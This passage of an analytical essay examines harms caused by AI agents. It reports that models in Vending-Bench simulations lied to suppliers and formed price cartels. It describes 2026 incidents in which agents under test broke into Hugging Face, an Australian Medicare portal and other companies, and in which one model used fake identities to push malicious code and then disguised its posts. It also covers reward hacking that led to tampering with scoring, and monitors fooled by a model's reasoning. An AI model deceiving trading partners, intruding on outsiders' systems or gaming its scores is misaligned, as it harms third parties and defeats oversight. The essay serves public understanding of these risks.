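People also use other people to act selfishly for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment on dividing money in which participants tended to choose human agents who would give the least away. Its own result is more hopeful. Delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a whole group loses out unless its members contribute enough. The die-roll and tax experiments are closer to selling to a stranger, even though their stakes were tiny, because a seller doesn't share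 the buyer's loss the way players in that game share the group's.

### Profit-seeking models in a simulation

Researchers have mostly used simulations to study what an agent does when it has months to pursue a profit, which a short experiment with volunteers can't show. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. It is told that it will be "judged solely" on its final bank balance. In an arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

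The balances and conduct in the table come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), except for the report that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, which comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Average final balance, running alone | Deceived suppliers | Fixed prices with rivals in the arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
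| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | No |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and had been refused a discount to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that the price was $1.00, and the new supplier matched it. This resembles the bike sale, except that here a lie changed the price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that it hadn't been charged for.

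When models fix prices, customers pay more. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how an earlier model, Opus 4.6, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded rivals who were buying drinks at $1.50 to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. This undercutting hurt the rivals, while customers saved only one cent per drink.

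Astra made the most money and never lied, so deception wasn't necessary for success. But a company choosing between the two Claude models by bank balance would have picked Opus 5, which joined cartels, over Opus 5.5, which considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it. Conduct also hasn't improved steadily with each version. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 had dropped most of its predecessors' misconduct and fixed prices less often. Opus 5 then fixed prices in every game.

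The suppliers and customers in these runs were simulated, so nobody lost anything. The instructions push hard towards profit, and a model that recognises a simulation may treat a lie as a move in a game. TechRepublic rightly cautions that the result doesn't prove that Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business. The runs show that some current models will deceive a trading partner to meet a profit target, but they don't show how often this would harm real firms.

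Agents running real businesses have mostly lost money for their owners so far. Futurism describes one that ran a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices and bankrupted it by ordering items that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models start real online shops. In early December 2026 it listed 15 shops, all losing money. They had made only 12 sales in total, so the agents had had little opportunity to cheat customers.

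### Applications and reports that cost little to send

An agent can also impose a cost on people who never agree to a deal, simply by writing to them. A written job application used to tell an employer something beyond its contents, namely that the applicant thought the job worth the effort. Take a freelancer whose time is worth $20 an hour and who would gain $500 from getting a job. If a good proposal takes her an hour, she should send it only when her chance of success is above

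20 / 500 = 4%

If an AI system writes the proposal and she spends three minutes on it, her cost is $1 and the threshold falls to 0.2%. The employer receives more proposals and learns less from each, but each one takes as long to read as before.

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found this loss of information in the market for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal along with the wage they want. Before language models were widely used, employers would pay significantly more for workers who sent more customised proposals, and workers used customisation to signal their ability. Afterwards, customisation became a far less informative signal. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reached the same conclusion about cover letters on the site.

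Employers lose out, and so do able workers, who can no longer stand out by writing careful proposals. The loss may be larger on platforms that, unlike Freelancer, don't limit how many applications each worker can send. *Signaling in the Age of AI* warns that the damage could also be worse in labour markets where employers have fewer other credible signals.

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, had a similar problem with bug reports. From 2019 they paid people who found security flaws in it, and by mid-2025 they had paid over $90,000 for 81 flaws, an average of about $1,100 each. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on the blog of curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, says that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop, meaning worthless machine-written text, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. The project received about two reports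 a week, so its maintainers had to assess about ten weeks of reports to find one flaw.

AI was not the only cause of this. About three-quarters of the reports were neither genuine nor obvious slop, though Stenberg suspected that AI had helped with many of them. The volume kept growing, and ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

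Stenberg had tried gentler measures first. LWN, a news site that covers free software, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Ending the payments removed the reason to send a worthless report, but it also took the reward from honest researchers.

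AI tools have helped curl too. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. But people who send bad reports don't compensate maintainers for the time spent reading them. Metered pricing wouldn't change this, because it would charge senders only for the text.

### Cheaper deals and help for weaker parties

Defenders of agents can reply that this argument counts the losses but leaves out trades that wouldn't happen without agents. Suppose a lamp is worth $10 to its owner and $30 to a stranger across town, but they don't trade because finding each other and haggling would take $25 worth of their time and effort. If agents reduced that to $1 worth, the two of them would be $19 better off in total. That is a new gain, unlike the $10 a better agent might win from a weaker one, which only moves from one person to another.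 With enough new trades, even people with weak agents could be better off overall.

Project Deal offers some support. The agents found buyers for goods that had been sitting in people's homes, participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic suggests that agents may add value by reducing friction in the market. But the $100 budgets encouraged people to buy, and one agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The experiment also had no comparison group that traded without agents, so there is no way to tell how many of the 186 deals would have happened anyway.

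Agents might also help people who are bad at bargaining or too shy to try. Employees who asked for a friendly approach did about as well as those who wanted a tough one when differences in asking prices are accounted for, which is mildly encouraging. But people set those prices themselves, so a seller who undervalues her goods may get too little even with a good agent. An agent can also help a freelancer who writes poorly send a polished proposal, but this helps less as employers stop trusting polished writing.

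How well a tenant's agent can bargain against a landlord's depends on what the tenant and landlord can each afford, and on whose interests the agent serves. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) examines four older technologies that promised to act for users, including the ad blocker. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting "acceptable" ads through by default and charged larger advertisers for a place on its list of allowed ads. The blocker still worked for its users, but part of its income now came from advertisers.

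Recipients facing a flood of applications and bug reports written by software can use software to sort them, as they did with spam. In Gamba and colleagues' history of spam filters, filtering substantially improved people's inboxes, but over the same period people lost most of their organised ability to challenge how it was done. An honest applicant could face the same difficulty if an employer's agent discards their letter. Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern forming for AI agents. Technology companies sit on the board that governs the main protocol for connecting agents to other services, while users' organisations have no formal standing there, although the rules are new enough that they can still be changed.

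### From a user's goal to an outsider's loss

Social media feeds harmed outsiders through the actions of readers, who could have chosen not to comment on an angry post or reshare it. When a user gives an agent a goal, the agent sends its message directly to a supplier, an employer or a software maintainer.

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, most human agents refused to cheat as fully as they were told to, even though refusing cost them money. A firm that replaces its sales staff with software loses the people who might have refused to lie to a customer, and has to rely instead on whatever safeguards the developer built into the model.

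The harm can also occur without an audience. A false quote from a rival costs one supplier a little money, and the total grows with the number of deals. The supplier has the email, but he can't tell that the quote is false unless he sees the rival's real prices. Andon Labs caught the lies because it could read the models' private reasoning and all the information available to them, and no trading partner has that access.

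Anthropic warns that businesses could start to optimise for the attention of AI agents, as online shops have for human attention. Sellers would then learn which wording makes a buyer's agent choose their product and write more of it, as political parties say they did when Facebook changed its ranking. The user would pay for the product without having seen the wording that influenced the agent's choice.

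## AI agents that entered outsiders' systems

An agent that lies to a supplier to get a lower price is at least pursuing what its user wants, but in 2026 agents also broke into the systems of companies and a government agency without being asked to by a user or developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing or training the agents, and none intended them to act against real outsiders.

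### What the victims lost

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and keys its services use). The company rebuilt the compromised machines, began replacing credentials, brought in outside specialists and advised users to change their access tokens. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible but did not know whose agent it was.

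On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the intrusion as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve a test of hacking ability. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

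In June, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent broke in after the portal denied it access to certain information, and that it accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

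Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In one case, a real company that had no part in the exercise had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from that company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic adds that the model downloaded customers' email addresses, took their chat histories and deleted an account.

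Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. The model had tried to quit the exercise eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept it running.

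Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that, according to Google, the model did no damage and disconnected once it identified the companies as real. Google has not named the companies, so outsiders must rely on its account of any damage.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though the people who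 dealt with the agent lost some time, as curl's maintainers did in handling worthless bug reports.

### From the act to the public

The table counts each delay from the first day of the act and gives a range or a limit where only the month is known. The Medicare dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

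| Case | Act | Who found it | Victim knew | Public knew | Days until victim knew | Days until public knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | August or later | After 31 August | At least 182 | More than 212 |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July (two of three) | 30 July | 88–117 for the earliest | 91–120 for the earliest |
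| Google | May | Irregular, a testing firm | July | 18 September | 31–91 | 110–140 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 11 September | 24 September | 84 | 97 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July | 16 July | At most 7 | 7 |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | At most 10 | 10 |
| Facebook's ranking change | Early 2018 | Facebook staff, by 2019 | No single victim | 2021 | – | More than 1,000 |

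The public learned of all these acts faster than it learned of the internal evidence about Facebook's 2018 change. Even the 97-day delay in the Medicare case was less than a tenth of Facebook's. But a table of 2026 incidents compiled in 2026 can't include one that takes three years to surface, so it makes delays look shorter than they are. Facebook announced its ranking change at the time, but evidence of the effects took years to come out because they are much harder to detect than a break-in.

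OpenAI was responsible for most of the Medicare delay, and the government for some of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach in its own records, then at least another 29 to email the agency. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for about 36 hours. The government then took 13 days to tell the public, and during that time the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

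Google's delay in disclosing the breaches was mostly a choice. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* reports that Irregular says it told Google and the affected companies in July. Google thought public disclosure unnecessary because the companies had suffered no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise, but the three companies had not invited people to look for flaws, as curl did by offering a bug bounty.

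### Test scores in place of user metrics

These agents were being tested or trained, not serving customers, so there was no user-side metric that could have missed the harm. The incidents therefore can't show that an A/B test of a released product would miss a break-in.

The agents did have a narrow target, however. Hugging Face believes that OpenAI's agents broke in to steal the answers to the test they were taking. If so, they were pursuing a high score at the expense of an outsider whose interests the score did not measure. This resembles the argument about social media feeds, except that the target was a test score.

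An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports the comparison. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks where models had found, or could find, ways to score well without doing the work. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. Anthropic chose the tasks to produce a bad model and simulated all the victims, so the experiment shows that flawed scoring can cause such behaviour but not how much it contributed to the real incidents.

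The incidents are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. In its July review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

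AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, which is reassuring, although Anthropic ran the check itself. The Medicare case comes closest to ordinary use, because any customer might ask an agent to look up health spending, but the agent in that case lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

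### Proving a single act

Despite this caveat, the harm differs in kind from what feeds do. The researchers who hid hostile posts on X could detect the effect only by comparing hundreds of people with a control group, and no participant could have known whether the feed had changed her feelings. Hugging Face didn't need a control group, because it recovered roughly 17,600 of the intruder's actions from its logs and could work out from them what the intruder had touched.

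A break-in also shows what needs to be fixed. Hugging Face closed the hole and replaced credentials, and AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert. Services Australia took the portal offline on the day its staff confirmed the weakness. If a social media company finds that its feed has made a country slightly more hostile, the only comparable thing it can switch off is the feed itself. Even an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), could record the Hugging Face break-in as a dated event with an identifiable victim.

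However, Hugging Face had trouble analysing its evidence of the attack it had suffered. Its staff first tried leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters, which are meant to stop users from harming others, blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

Logs are weaker evidence of why an agent acted than of what it did. In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, largely because Claude had written that it thought the targets were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Its later analysis found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. When Anthropic showed a fresh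 copy of the internal research model each clue separately, the copy judged that 66% of the clues pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% for the original model during the incident.

The same model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Google similarly argues that the Gemini incidents were not misalignment because the model stopped when it realised what it was doing. Gemini may stop reliably, but outsiders can't repeat the test because Google hasn't said which version was involved.

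### The incidents nobody has found

This kind of harm may be easier to prove and correct than the harm from feeds, but the known cases may be only some of those that have occurred. The best evidence for undiscovered cases is that, of the four organisations whose systems agents entered and whose own detection is documented, only Hugging Face caught the intruder. Services Australia had not detected the Medicare breach, and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected theirs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

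Many of the other discoveries followed from Hugging Face's. Its disclosure led to OpenAI's, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it started after the Hugging Face attack. AISI made its discovery separately. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder, several other victims might still not know that an agent had entered their systems.

Searching once may not be enough either. Anthropic's first review missed the January case, which the company found only while gathering records for outside investigators. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further case as severe as the four it knew of. This suggests that few serious cases remain hidden at Anthropic. But when the company tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, it found that they would have missed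 the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. Few smaller developers could afford that, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home may keep no records.

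Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt by developers to show off powerful new models. That fits poorly with the order of events, since Hugging Face reported its break-in before it knew whose agent was responsible, and Google kept quiet until journalists asked.

Someone who finds such a break-in can usually prove it and often fix the weakness within days. But apart from Hugging Face's discovery, the people running the agents found most of these break-ins, and they could decide how soon to tell the victims. No one knows how many cases remain undiscovered. The known cases also come from a narrow set of tests, since one firm, Irregular, built the environments in which all of Anthropic's cases occurred and ran the tests that produced Google's.

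### Pauses, inquiries and outside investigators

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of the problem. It also paused higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August most of that training had resumed, though some high-risk tasks were still waiting for human review. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now instruct the model on what is off limits, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen.

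Newer models may also behave better. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real targets.

OpenAI shut down the unreleased model that had done much of the hacking at Hugging Face and restricted researchers' access to it. At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said that the company was checking tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He promised that OpenAI would notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. There is some evidence that it has begun to do so, since KBC's *OpenAI admits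 response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

Australia has set up a task force and a forensic investigation, and is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law. It is also considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A reporting rule would address the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the breach and the agency did not. It would do less about the preceding 54 days, before OpenAI knew, unless it also required developers to search their records.

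The breaches also prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for an industry-wide slowdown in AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to check its account of the incidents. METR can read records from beyond the period of the incidents and question Anthropic employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. AISI also plans to have METR review the incident AISI was involved in.
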